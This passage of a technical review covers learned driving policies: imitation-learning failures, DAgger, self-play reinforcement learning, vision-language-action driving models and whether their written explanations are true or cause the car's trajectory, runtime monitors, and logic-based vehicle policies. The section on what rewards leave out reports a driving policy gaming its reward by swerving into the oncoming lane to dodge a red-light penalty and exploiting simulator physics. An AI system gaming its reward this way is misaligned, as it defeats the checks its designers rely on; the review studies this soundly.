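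Some tasks do show this quadratic growth, but driving often allows recovery. Ross and colleagues also proved a bound that takes recovery into account. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately, and let ε now be the error rate in situations the policy itself creates. The extra cost is then at most uTε. If a good driver needs five steps to straighten the car, u is 5, and with an ε of 0.001 the extra cost over 100 steps is at most 0.5. A car can recover in this way from a half-metre drift on an empty road, but perhaps not from the same drift beside a cyclist. Ordinary imitation learning does not guarantee that the new ε is small, because it trains only on the expert's situations.

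### Copying the car's own motion

A policy can also learn to rely on the wrong input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. Two identical networks learn to drive from camera images, one with the dashboard visible and the other with it masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the first network learns to brake when the light is on. This matches the recordings almost perfectly, but on the road the light comes on only after the car has started braking, so it can't prompt the network to start. Causal confusion is the mistake of treating an effect of the expert's action as its cause.

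Extra information can therefore make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that compared two networks, identical except that one also received the car's past positions. The network with this history predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when driving, it covered about half the distance of the other network and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38, although the number of collisions varied a lot between runs.

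A policy can easily learn to repeat the car's past motion, because drivers seldom change what they are doing from one tenth of a second to the next. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. If the wait lasts 30 seconds, with ten decisions a second, a policy that always repeats its last action is wrong in only one of 300 decisions, but the car never sets off. Withholding past actions from the policy may not help, because networks commonly infer them from successive images, according to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021).

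This shortcut probably explains why Diffusion Planner's score on nuPlan's Test14 scenarios fell from 89.19 to 78.65 when it received the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turn. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* reports that hiding these inputs at random during training raised the score to 82.90, still below the score without them.

A planner without the car's current speed as an input can propose a trajectory the car cannot follow. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) tested VaVAM, a camera-based planner that lacks this input. At highway speeds, VaVAM produced trajectories much slower than the car was already moving. When the controller tried to follow them, the hard braking they implied turned into sideways swerves that took the car off the road.

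Researchers disagree about what causes these failures. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes them to distribution shift caused by the policy's own actions, and proposes measuring the shift and correcting for it. Data from the right situations will solve the problem if the shift is the only cause, but as the paper accepts, even unlimited recordings will not be enough if the expert was reacting to something the network cannot observe. De Haan and colleagues proposed finding out by experiment which inputs actually cause the expert's actions. Because n candidate inputs give 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, they trained one network that works with any subset of its inputs, then found the best subset by letting the network act or by asking an expert.

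No general fix has emerged since. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that each known case has needed its own remedy or expensive questions to an expert, and that nobody has shown a remedy for one case to work for another.

### Good predictions and poor driving

Open-loop evaluation hides both problems because it always returns the car to the recorded human path. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) used the nuPlan benchmark to measure how misleading open-loop evaluation can be. They gave each planner an open-loop score for its 8-second plans and two closed-loop scores.

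| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, non-reactive | Closed-loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM (rule-based) | 38 | 76 | 77 |

The three planners with the best open-loop scores drove worst. IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, is a formula published in 2000 that beat every learned planner in the comparison. It follows the centre of the lane and sets the acceleration to

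dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²],

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s* the desired gap, a the maximum acceleration and δ a constant. The car speeds up unless it is close to its target speed or to the vehicle ahead. In one scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely on the road, which gave it a high closed-loop score and a low open-loop score. PDM-Open chose the human's lane, accumulated small errors and left the road.

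PDM-Open receives only the centre line of its route and two seconds of the car's own motion, with no information about other road users. Given only the car's current motion, it still scored 69 in open loop. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reported a similar weakness in nuScenes, another widely used dataset, where planning from the car's own motion alone could match the best open-loop results. PlanCNN, the best driver among the learned planners, does not receive the car's own motion.

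Dauner and colleagues then raised PDM-Closed's open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how it drove. The simulator's controller uses only the first 2 seconds of each plan, so they left those 2 seconds alone and trained a network to correct the rest. When the network corrected the whole plan, the closed-loop score in reactive traffic fell from 92 to 58.

The comparison favours the rule-based planners in some ways. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the nuPlan benchmark paper, acknowledges that the IDM planner may have an unfair advantage in reactive mode, because the simulated traffic also follows IDM. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, but it chooses among 15 candidate trajectories with a scoring function that closely resembles the benchmark's own. Neither point explains why IDM also beat the learned planners in non-reactive traffic.

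Learned planners have since become much better at driving, but they can still improve on one kind of score while getting worse on the other. After Da Col and colleagues trained LTFv6, another camera-based planner, further on recorded human trajectories, its average distance from the human path over 3 seconds improved from 4.34 to 0.60 metres, but its closed-loop score worsened from 26.5 to 12.8 out of 100.

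### Practising recovery

The easiest remedy is to add recoveries to the recordings. The Diffusion Planner team shifts the car's starting state at random, then computes a physically possible path from there back to the recorded trajectory. Without these shifts, the Test14 score dropped from 89.19 to 76.53, the largest loss in the team's published comparison of training choices. With the shifts but without the computed return path, the score was 83.78, probably because the target trajectory then begins with a jump that no car could make.

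Engineers have to guess in advance which errors the policy will make. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, removes the guesswork by collecting the errors. Ross and colleagues introduced it in their 2010 paper, and it works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the policy drive, and record every situation it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
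4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and go back to step 2.

Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds of DAgger, at least one of the policies it produces has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the situations collected. This bound grows in proportion to T as long as u stays small. In a racing game whose track floats in space, ordinary imitation did not improve with more laps of expert data, because nearly all the laps looked alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

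Step 3 is difficult on real roads. Engineers cannot let a half-trained policy drive towards a cyclist to find out what a human would do next, and a person cannot label millions of situations. Da Col and colleagues replaced the human with a second policy, the teacher, which they trained by trial and error in a simple simulator. The teacher received exact positions and a map, so it needed no rendered images. The camera-based policy, the student, then drove in AlpaSim, an Nvidia simulator that reconstructs real scenes from recordings. The teacher drove on for a few seconds from each situation the student reached, and its path became the student's new target.

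On 441 scenes kept out of training, LTFv6's closed-loop score rose from 26.5 to 41.8 and VaVAM's from 3.9 to 37.1. A controller that limits braking and cornering forces together then raised VaVAM's score to 50.6. These scores are still low. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays from a corridor around the recorded path, and even the teacher scored only 64.8 under the same conditions. After this training, LTFv6 also caused collisions in 23.4% of scenes, up from 10.2%. The researchers attribute the rise to the car driving further before each run ended, and calculate that the distance between collisions was about the same.

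Of three teachers, the one that drove worst was the most effective at training a student. In tests without camera images, two teachers with a memory of past situations scored about 97, while the one without memory scored 93. But the students of the teachers with memory drove only 66% and 56% as far between infractions as their teachers did, compared with 90% for the student of the teacher without memory. A teacher with memory can base its answer on events that the student has no record of, so the student cannot learn the rule behind it.

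Carmakers can also get expert answers from drivers, who take over when an assistance system makes a mistake. Each takeover starts in a situation that the policy drove into. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) used such takeovers to train an existing policy further, raising its success rate in five categories of difficult scenarios from 70.87% to 81.60%. Directly imitating the takeovers raised it to only 75.30%. When a pedestrian stepped into the car's path in one scenario, the original policy braked at about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian. The retrained policy braked earlier, at 3.8 metres per second squared, and nearly stopped in time to let the pedestrian cross.

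Training on recoveries can also take little computation. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot, a driver-assistance system already in use, and came third in the 2026 AlpaSim challenge after a final training stage of about one hour on a single graphics processor. Nearly all the improvement over training on recordings came from examples in which the policy corrected its own sideways errors.

### Learning from reward

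Reinforcement learning doesn't need expert answers. The policy drives in a simulator, which returns a reward after each step, a number that is positive for reaching a waypoint and negative for a collision. Training makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. This directly optimises the consequences of driving, but it takes a lot of practice. In the tests without images, Da Col and colleagues' student needed 6,800 simulated drives to reach 95% of its teacher's score, while reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million.

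Training in simulation is computationally practical if the simulator represents vehicles as boxes and doesn't render images. Training also needs other road users who react, which self-play provides by having copies of the policy control every road user. As the policy improves, the surrounding traffic also drives better, which *TerraZero* (2026) describes as an automatic curriculum.

In the largest demonstration, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) trained a policy over 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in a simulator called Gigaflow, without any human data. Training took under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors and cost less than $5 per million kilometres. A single network with 6 million parameters controlled cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, with up to 150 in each simulated world. The reward combined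 progress towards a goal with penalties for collisions, leaving the lane, running red lights and harsh movements. Each road user received its own random weights for these terms, so some drove cautiously and a few would drive against the traffic. The policy did not have access to other road users' weights, so it had to cope with all these driving styles.

The policy beat the best previous results on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks without training on any of them. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The team examined each one and blamed none on the policy. It attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles running red lights.

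In a long simulation of self-play traffic, the policy drove more than 3 million kilometres on average between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the comparison is weak evidence about real safety. For this test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion, let the policy act more often and set every road user's weights to put safety first, so the policy shared the road only with cautious copies of itself. They also stress that they worked only in simulation and largely left out perception.

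Reproducing Gigaflow's result has proved difficult. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed a similar recipe on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy the policy. Their main network had a tenth of Gigaflow's parameters and trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. It scored 29 out of 100 on a set of CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored 93. Scale may explain much of the gap, but they also traced specific failures to the reward and the simulator.

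Policies trained only against themselves can also settle on conventions that human drivers do not share. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses this problem by rewarding behaviour that a model of human driving rates as likely. The Tartu policy provides an example of such a convention. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road that should give way. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the give-way lines from the policy, its yielding changed in only one encounter. Two copies of this policy can negotiate a junction safely, but a human driver on the side road would not expect the car on the main road to give way.

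### What the reward leaves out

Penalties in a reward discourage bad behaviour but do not forbid it. In the Tartu simulator, reaching a waypoint adds 0.25 to the reward, and the penalty for crossing a red light varies from 0 to 1 between drivers. A driver with a penalty of 0.1 gets more reward by running the light whenever waiting would make it miss a waypoint. The researchers varied the penalty deliberately and set it to 1 for testing. Even then, the policy sometimes avoided the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane, because the simulator represented each light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction and only penalised cars that touched the line. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed. Most of the rest came from a difference in definitions, because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not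 fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

Engineers can also leave out a rule. *AXE* (2026), another entry in the AlpaSim challenge, acknowledges that its planner can drive through a red light because its training labels do not include the state of traffic lights.

A policy can also exploit errors in the simulated physics. In early Tartu experiments, the policy took sharp bends at speeds impossible on a real road, until the researchers limited the grip of the tyres. They also had to vary the strength of the steering and acceleration at random. Without that variation, in CARLA the policy steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress.

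A high reward therefore cannot replace verification. Engineers have to write the specification separately, in terms of what must happen on the road. The rule "the car never enters the junction while its light is red" would catch the detour through the oncoming lane, which "the car never touches the red line" would miss. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for entering on red, but they have not yet found a general algorithm that decides whether a car has yielded at a line. Until someone defines yielding precisely enough for a computer to check, engineers cannot reward it directly or prove that a policy does it.

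## Driving models that reason in language

Most of the planners described so far output a trajectory without giving a reason for it. A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and outputs language and driving actions, so it can write an explanation alongside each trajectory. Behind the cyclist, for example, it might write "keep distance to the cyclist because a car is approaching in the opposite lane" and output a trajectory that slows the car to 5 metres per second. Developers expect such explanations to improve driving in rare situations and to make the policy easier to check.

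### From camera images to acceleration and curvature

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), by the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes one of these models in detail. The version the researchers tested uses two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto. A vision encoder cuts each image into patches and converts them into tokens, 160 for an image of 448 by 280 pixels. The car's recent motion is also converted into tokens, and all the tokens go into Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA had trained to answer questions about physical scenes.

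Cosmos-Reason then writes an explanation one token at a time. A second network, the action expert, produces the trajectory by flow matching, in five or ten steps from random noise. At each step, it reads the language model's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far, including the image tokens. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no other interface between the two parts in the code that NVIDIA released. The action expert therefore has access to the scene as well as the explanation, and nothing in the architecture forces the trajectory to follow the text.

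The action expert outputs an acceleration a and a curvature κ for each of 64 time steps of Δt = 0.1 seconds, which makes 6.4 seconds in total. A simple motion model converts these into a path. In each step, the speed v and the heading θ change to

v′ = v + aΔt and θ′ = θ + κvΔt + ½κaΔt².

In one step at 15 metres per second, a curvature of 0.01 per metre (a bend with a 100-metre radius) turns the car by about 0.86 degrees, and braking at 3 metres per second squared slows it by 0.3 metres per second. The researchers first trained the model on positions, but sensor noise in the recordings made that training less stable.

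During training, the language model also learns to write trajectories as tokens, two for each time step, so that explanations and actions share one sequence. At inference, generating those tokens would take 222 milliseconds, while five steps of flow matching take 9 milliseconds.

### Teaching a model to give reasons

NVIDIA needed recordings with explanations attached to train the model, and the researchers found three faults in existing datasets. Some explanations were vague, such as advice to be cautious. Others listed facts with no bearing on the decision, such as sunny weather. Others cited events that happened after the decision, because the person or model writing the label had watched the whole video. A label could then attribute the driver's braking to a pedestrian who only appeared afterwards, which is a form of causal confusion.

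The researchers designed a labelling procedure, Chain of Causation, to prevent these faults:

1. Choose a moment when the driver is about to act, usually half a second before the car changes its speed or position.
2. Watch only the two seconds before that moment, and list whatever could influence the decision, such as a cyclist ahead.
3. Watch the next six seconds, and pick what the driver did from a fixed list of seven decisions about speed and eight about sideways movement.
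4. Write an explanation that links the decision to causes from step 2, adding the route or a traffic rule where it applies.

For a driver who passes the cyclist, the decisions would be "acceleration for passing" and an "out-of-lane nudge" to the left. The resulting dataset has 700,000 video segments. People verify roughly a tenth of the labels, and large models such as GPT-5 produce the rest. The researchers also used GPT-5 to grade a sample of labels with true-or-false questions, and its grades matched human grades 92% of the time.

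The model first learned to drive from 80,000 hours of recordings. Supervised training on the labelled segments then maximized the probability of the recorded explanations and trajectories. This taught the model to write plausible explanations, but some cited things that were not in the scene, and others did not match the trajectory. At one stop sign, the model wrote that the car would stop and then accelerate, but in the trajectory it generated, the car stopped halfway and never moved again.

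Reinforcement learning was meant to correct this. The model produces several outputs for the same scene, and training gives more weight to those whose reward is above the group's average. If four outputs receive rewards of 2, 3, 3 and 4, the last gets the most weight. The reward has three parts. A large reasoning model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the label. A program converts the trajectory into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and gives a score of 1 if they match the explanation and 0 if they don't. The third part penalises collisions, jerky movement and distance from the human path.

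The table shows the effect of adding these rewards to a version of the model with 500 million parameters.

| Training | Distance from human path | Explanation grade | Agreement of text and trajectory | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + explanation reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + explanation and agreement rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
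| + all three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When the researchers rewarded only the explanation, its grade rose but the trajectory matched the explanation less often. Better-sounding text therefore doesn't indicate that the car will do what the text describes. The other gains in grade and agreement also warrant some caution, because the researchers measured them with the same grader and matching program that supplied the rewards.

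### How much the explanations improve driving

NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a baseline trained on the same segments that output only trajectories. For each scene, each model produced six trajectories, and the researchers measured how far the closest one was from the recorded path, averaged over 6 seconds. On difficult scenes, the error was 0.994 metres for the baseline and 0.868 metres for Alpamayo-R1, which the paper reports as a "12% improvement". On more ordinary scenes, Alpamayo-R1 reduced the error by about 5%, from 0.834 to 0.794 metres.

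A third model wrote short action labels without reasons. Its error on the difficult scenes was 0.928 metres, so about half of the improvement came from naming the action before planning it and half from adding the reasons.

Those are open-loop results, which can improve while driving gets worse. The researchers therefore ran the model in closed loop, on 75 difficult 20-second scenes in the AlpaSim simulator. The car left the road in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% for the baseline, a reduction of 35%. The difference of 6 percentage points is larger than the stated margins of 2 and 3 points. Close encounters with other road users fell by 25%, but only from 4% to 3% of scenes, with margins of 3 and 2 points. One percent of 75 scenes is less than one scene, so the test doesn't show that reasoning prevents close encounters. When the researchers counted only the encounters for which the car was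 responsible, the average distance between events was 0.86 kilometres for the baseline and 0.87 for Alpamayo-R1. The simulated traffic also did not react to the car.

On a powerful workstation graphics card, the model takes 99 milliseconds to turn images into a trajectory, including 70 milliseconds to write a 40-token explanation. The baseline takes 29 milliseconds. At 15 metres per second, the car travels about a metre in the extra 70 milliseconds. The researchers also drove a test car through city streets without human intervention, but they do not report how far it drove.

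### The 2026 models

NVIDIA announced Alpamayo as an open product line in January 2026. The first two models, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, have 10 billion parameters each, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*. NVIDIA released a much larger model in August. *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) lists 32 billion parameters for its vision-language model and 2.3 billion for its action expert. It also lists about 115,000 hours of video and 3.7 million explanations as training data. The model can use up to seven cameras, which cover all sides of the car.

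Alpamayo 2 Super, the larger model, drives only slightly better than Alpamayo 1.5 in NVIDIA's own tests. On 1,434 difficult samples, the closest of its six trajectories was 0.911 metres from the human path on average, against 0.916 metres for Alpamayo 1.5. On 913 closed-loop scenes, its AlpaSim score was 1.50 ± 0.13, against 1.37 ± 0.10, so the two ranges overlap. On NVIDIA's benchmark of driving explanations, it scored 0.433, while GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.502. Alpamayo 2 Super needs more than 70 gigabytes of graphics memory, and NVIDIA offers it mainly for work outside the car, such as labelling recordings and training smaller models.

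NVIDIA introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a small model with 2 billion parameters, in November 2026. It writes an explanation only when the situation requires one, which saves time in routine driving. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports 160 to 190 milliseconds from images to trajectory on the company's in-vehicle computer. Closed-loop reinforcement learning improved the model's driving performance by 48.9% over the best version trained without it. This gain came from practice in simulation, so it is weak evidence about the value of written reasoning.

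KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a diffusion planner that has 68 million parameters and does not use language. Its only inputs are a front camera, the car's speed and optional points along the route. It scored higher in AlpaSim than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, although it is about 150 times smaller and was trained on 1,800 hours of public data. About 7 of those hours came from AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have helped. The systems differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of reasoning, but the result shows that a planner can reach these scores without reasoning in language.

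### Whether the explanation is true

The other expected benefit is easier checking. NVIDIA advertises "inspectable decisions" and expects explanations to help engineers find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action generation. It also uses the explanations in its safety validation.

If a model writes "overtake the cyclist because the opposite lane is clear", its explanation can fail in three ways. The lane may not be clear, the trajectory may stay behind the cyclist, or the text may have no influence on the trajectory, so that the car would have pulled out whatever the model wrote. Each needs its own test, because an explanation can pass any one test and fail the others. Each test would support a different part of a safety argument.

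A true explanation is evidence that the model recognised what was important in the scene. If engineers could check explanations against the actual scene, false ones would point them to perception faults they might miss if they saw only the trajectory.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) made such a check by hand for Alpamayo 1.5 in *Drive the Thoughts*. They ran the model in AlpaSim, collected 150 explanations and judged each one without looking at the trajectory. An explanation counted as reliable if the images supported every cause it cited, the proposed manoeuvre was safe, and the manoeuvre followed logically from the causes. One hundred passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 contained a claim the images did not support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that was actually in the next lane.

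Explanations were most reliable for simple driving. They passed in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping and 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 10 cases of accelerating to overtake. In one failure, the model's explanation was "Nudge left to overtake the lead vehicle" while a car was coming the other way. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the one-third failure rate does not estimate how often explanations fail in everyday traffic. A single annotator labelled most of the cases.

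The reliability of the reasoning text also varies between models. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared Alpamayo 1, Alpamayo 1.5 and ORION in the CARLA simulator. With a pedestrian in the car's lane, ORION's text mentioned things that were not there in 50 to 72% of cases, depending on distance, compared with 17 to 21% for the Alpamayo models. Near a red light, ORION gave the colour correctly in only 54% of the cases where it mentioned the light. ORION had been trained on images from CARLA, unlike the Alpamayo models, so unfamiliar images don't explain its worse results.

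Both teams knew what was in the scene from human labels or the simulator, neither of which is available to a car on the road. NVIDIA has trained a model called AlpaJudge to score explanations. One version needs no reference answer, but the company describes AlpaJudge as a development tool for selecting training data and supplying rewards. Yu and colleagues leave screening explanations during driving to future work.

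### Whether the trajectory matches

An explanation can also serve as a specification for the next few seconds. If the model writes "keep lane", a runtime check can test whether the trajectory keeps the lane, without independently working out what the car should do. A mismatch would reveal a fault in the step from decision to path.

In Yu and colleagues' collection, 26 of the 100 reliable explanations came with a trajectory that did not match the explanation. One of these trajectories turned left into the kerb.

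The researchers built three monitors to detect such cases. The simplest looks for about 200 known phrases in the text, translates the trajectory into simple actions and compares the two. It caught 9 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 13 of the 74 matching pairs. The second gives the text and the trajectory's coordinates to a language model, which rates how well they agree. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, this monitor caught 18 mismatches and wrongly flagged 15 matching pairs.

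Many of the wrong flags came from bends in the road. In one scene, the model wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin. The road curved right, so the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading and seemed to contradict the text. Measured from the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as the text described. The third monitor therefore adds the trajectory's position relative to the lane, taken from a detailed map. With Opus 5.5, it caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching pairs.

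However, whether a trajectory matches its explanation does not reliably show whether it is safe. Annotators judged 9 of the 100 trajectories unsafe. The best monitor flagged 7 of them, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. The other two unsafe trajectories matched their explanations, so even a perfect comparison of text and trajectory would miss them. Yu and colleagues' baseline, a simple monitor that checks whether another road user is within two seconds' reach, caught 4 of the 9 and raised 33 false alarms. A stronger monitor that ignores the text might do better.

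The test also leaves out the 50 unreliable explanations, which came with another 8 unsafe trajectories. Nearly half of the unsafe trajectories in the collection therefore had explanations that the monitor could not use as a specification. In a separate set of 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, all with reliable explanations, the best monitor flagged 7.

Speed is another obstacle, because Alpamayo 1.5 produces a new plan every tenth of a second. A judge based on the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 3.75 seconds per plan. Jev 1.14, which outputs a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text, took about 0.1 seconds and caught 23 mismatches, but it wrongly flagged 22 matching pairs. Waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of a small judge's alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of mismatches it caught from 88% to 60%. All these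 tests used recorded plans, so nobody has yet shown that acting on the alarms would make a car safer.

### Whether the explanation causes the trajectory

Even a true explanation that matches the trajectory may not be the reason for it. The language model and the action expert could both respond to the same red light, one by writing "stop" and the other by braking. In that case, the explanation predicts the car's behaviour only as long as both parts react the same way. If the text causes the trajectory, engineers have better grounds for treating it as the policy's reason, and correcting the text should change what the car does.

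Nguyen and colleagues tested this by letting a model process a scene and then replacing its explanation with one of their own, leaving the images and the car's motion unchanged. They used the same random numbers in both runs, so any difference in the trajectory had to come from the text. As a control, they put the model's own explanation through the same replacement procedure, and the trajectory stayed exactly the same in all 24 experiments.

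ORION's text had agreed with its driving in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on the scene, but the replacements showed that this agreement had little to do with the text's meaning. The researchers wrote several texts that called for braking and one that called for acceleration, and only the acceleration text slowed the car more than usual. They then inserted an explanation that ORION had written while braking into a scene with an empty road. It shortened the planned distance over 3 seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The same text with its words in random order shortened the distance by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres.

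Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, a text about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to travel in 2 seconds by 0.35 metres, one about a car shortened it by 0.39, and one that called for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08. The effect builds up as the ego vehicle executes its plans. After 5.9 seconds of repeated texts about a car that wasn't there, the ego vehicle had travelled 20 metres less than normal.

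Yet Alpamayo 1.5 did worse than ORION when the researchers measured only how often text and driving agreed. When Alpamayo 1.5 approached a stopped car, its text and driving agreed in 13% of cases at medium range, because the vehicle it was driving had already slowed to a crawl while the model was still generating instructions to brake. Neither agreement nor disagreement is therefore enough to show whether the text affects the driving.

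The effect was three to five times weaker in Alpamayo 1, which had not received the later model's extra training to tie trajectories to explanations. Jeon and colleagues found something similar when they made Alpamayo 1 use one explanation for several trajectories instead of writing a new one for each. The trajectories remained about as varied as before, so most of the variety must have come from the random starting noise.

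A strong link between text and trajectory also lets errors in the text affect the driving. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and kept inserting the false statement that the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped when it wrote its own text. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it crashed in three of four trials. The false statement had no effect when there was a stopped car in the lane, apparently because the car was conspicuous enough to override the text. On an empty suburban road, the model's own text described speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and the model got stuck in all four trials. When the researchers replaced that text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time.

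These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads, because Alpamayo 1.5 trained on real camera images and the unfamiliar look of CARLA may have made it rely more on text. Nguyen and colleagues still expect the effects to go in the same direction on real roads. A safety argument that relies on explanations because they influence driving must therefore also show how the system catches false ones before they reach the action expert, or limits their influence when a mistake could cause a crash.

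Even in Alpamayo 1.5, the explanation does not account for the whole trajectory. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) measured which parts of its vision-language model matter for writing explanations and which matter for planning. The two sets mostly overlapped in the early and middle layers but differed in the later ones. When the researchers kept only the parts needed for explanations, the model still wrote sensible text but its trajectories got worse. Engineers who compress such a model to fit a car's computer therefore have to retest its driving, even if its explanations still look good.

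## Policies for vehicles that share information

Connected vehicles can send each other observations, such as the position of a car behind a bend. They can also send rules about what a vehicle may do, and these are much easier to check. *A Generative Policy Model for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Cunnington, Manatos and colleagues, 2019) describes a grammar-based model that learns such rules from examples. The rules are readable and determine whether a vehicle may carry out a driving task, such as adaptive speed control, in the current conditions. Despite its name, the model does not produce trajectories. Its answers are computed entirely from the rules, whereas the explanations that Alpamayo and ORION write may have little influence on what the car does.

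The work came out of DAIS-ITA, a research programme of the US and UK militaries, which wanted devices to keep working when they lose contact with a central command. *Generative Policies for Coalition Systems*, by Bertino, Russo and colleagues, describes a similar need on civilian roads. A vehicle's automation level alone doesn't determine what it may do, because governments may set conflicting rules, the weather changes, and local authorities may impose temporary limits around roadworks or emergency vehicles. In the 2019 design, a vehicle can learn from knowledge that nearby vehicles share.

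### A grammar with logical conditions

A context-free grammar is a list of rules for building strings out of parts. A small one for driving permissions might read:

- policy → decision, task
- decision → "approve" or "reject"
- task → "adaptive speed control" or "turn at junction"

This grammar produces four strings, including "approve adaptive speed control". It is context-free because each part expands regardless of what surrounds it, so the grammar allows both "approve" and "reject" for every task in any weather.

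Law, Russo and colleagues (2019), in *Representing and Learning Grammars in Answer Set Programming*, introduced answer set grammars, which attach logical conditions to the rules of a context-free grammar. The conditions are short programs in a logic language. In the example, the rule for adaptive speed control could carry two lines:

`level(1) :- not severe_weather.`

`level(5) :- severe_weather.`

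The sign ":-" means "if", so the task needs automation level 1 normally and level 5 in severe weather. The condition "not severe_weather" holds whenever the solver, the program that evaluates the conditions, cannot derive that the weather is severe.

The rule for the whole policy could carry two constraints:

`:- decision(approve)@1, level(T)@2, vehicle(V), T > V.`

`:- decision(approve)@1, level(T)@2, region(R), T > R.`

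A line that starts with ":-" forbids the combination that follows it. @1 refers to the first part of the string, the decision, and @2 to the second part, the task. Together the two lines forbid approving a task whose level T exceeds the vehicle's level V or the region's level R.

To test a string, the solver gathers the conditions from every grammar rule used to build it and adds facts about the current situation. It then looks for an answer set, a consistent set of conclusions that follow from the rules and facts. If one exists, the string belongs to the grammar's language in that situation. For example, adaptive speed control is a level 1 task in calm weather, so a level 3 vehicle in a level 4 region may use it. In severe weather it becomes a level 5 task, which exceeds both the vehicle's level and the region's. This breaks both constraints, so "approve adaptive speed control" is no longer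 in the language. The grammar also needs a third constraint that forbids "reject" when a task is within both limits, or it would permit both "approve" and "reject" for that task.

### Learning the conditions from examples

Engineers set the grammar in advance, and the learner looks only for the conditions. It receives a set of candidate conditions, called the hypothesis space, and examples that each pair a string with a situation. It must select candidates so that every accepted string belongs to the language in its situation and no rejected string does. Bertino and colleagues convert this problem into a task for ILASP, a program that learns logical rules and constraints from examples (Law, Russo and Broda, 2020, *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*).

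Suppose the hypothesis space contains three possible grounds for forbidding approval: T > V, T > R and T > 2. Four examples are enough to choose among them.

| Task level T | Vehicle level V | Region level R | Is "approve" acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | no |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | no |

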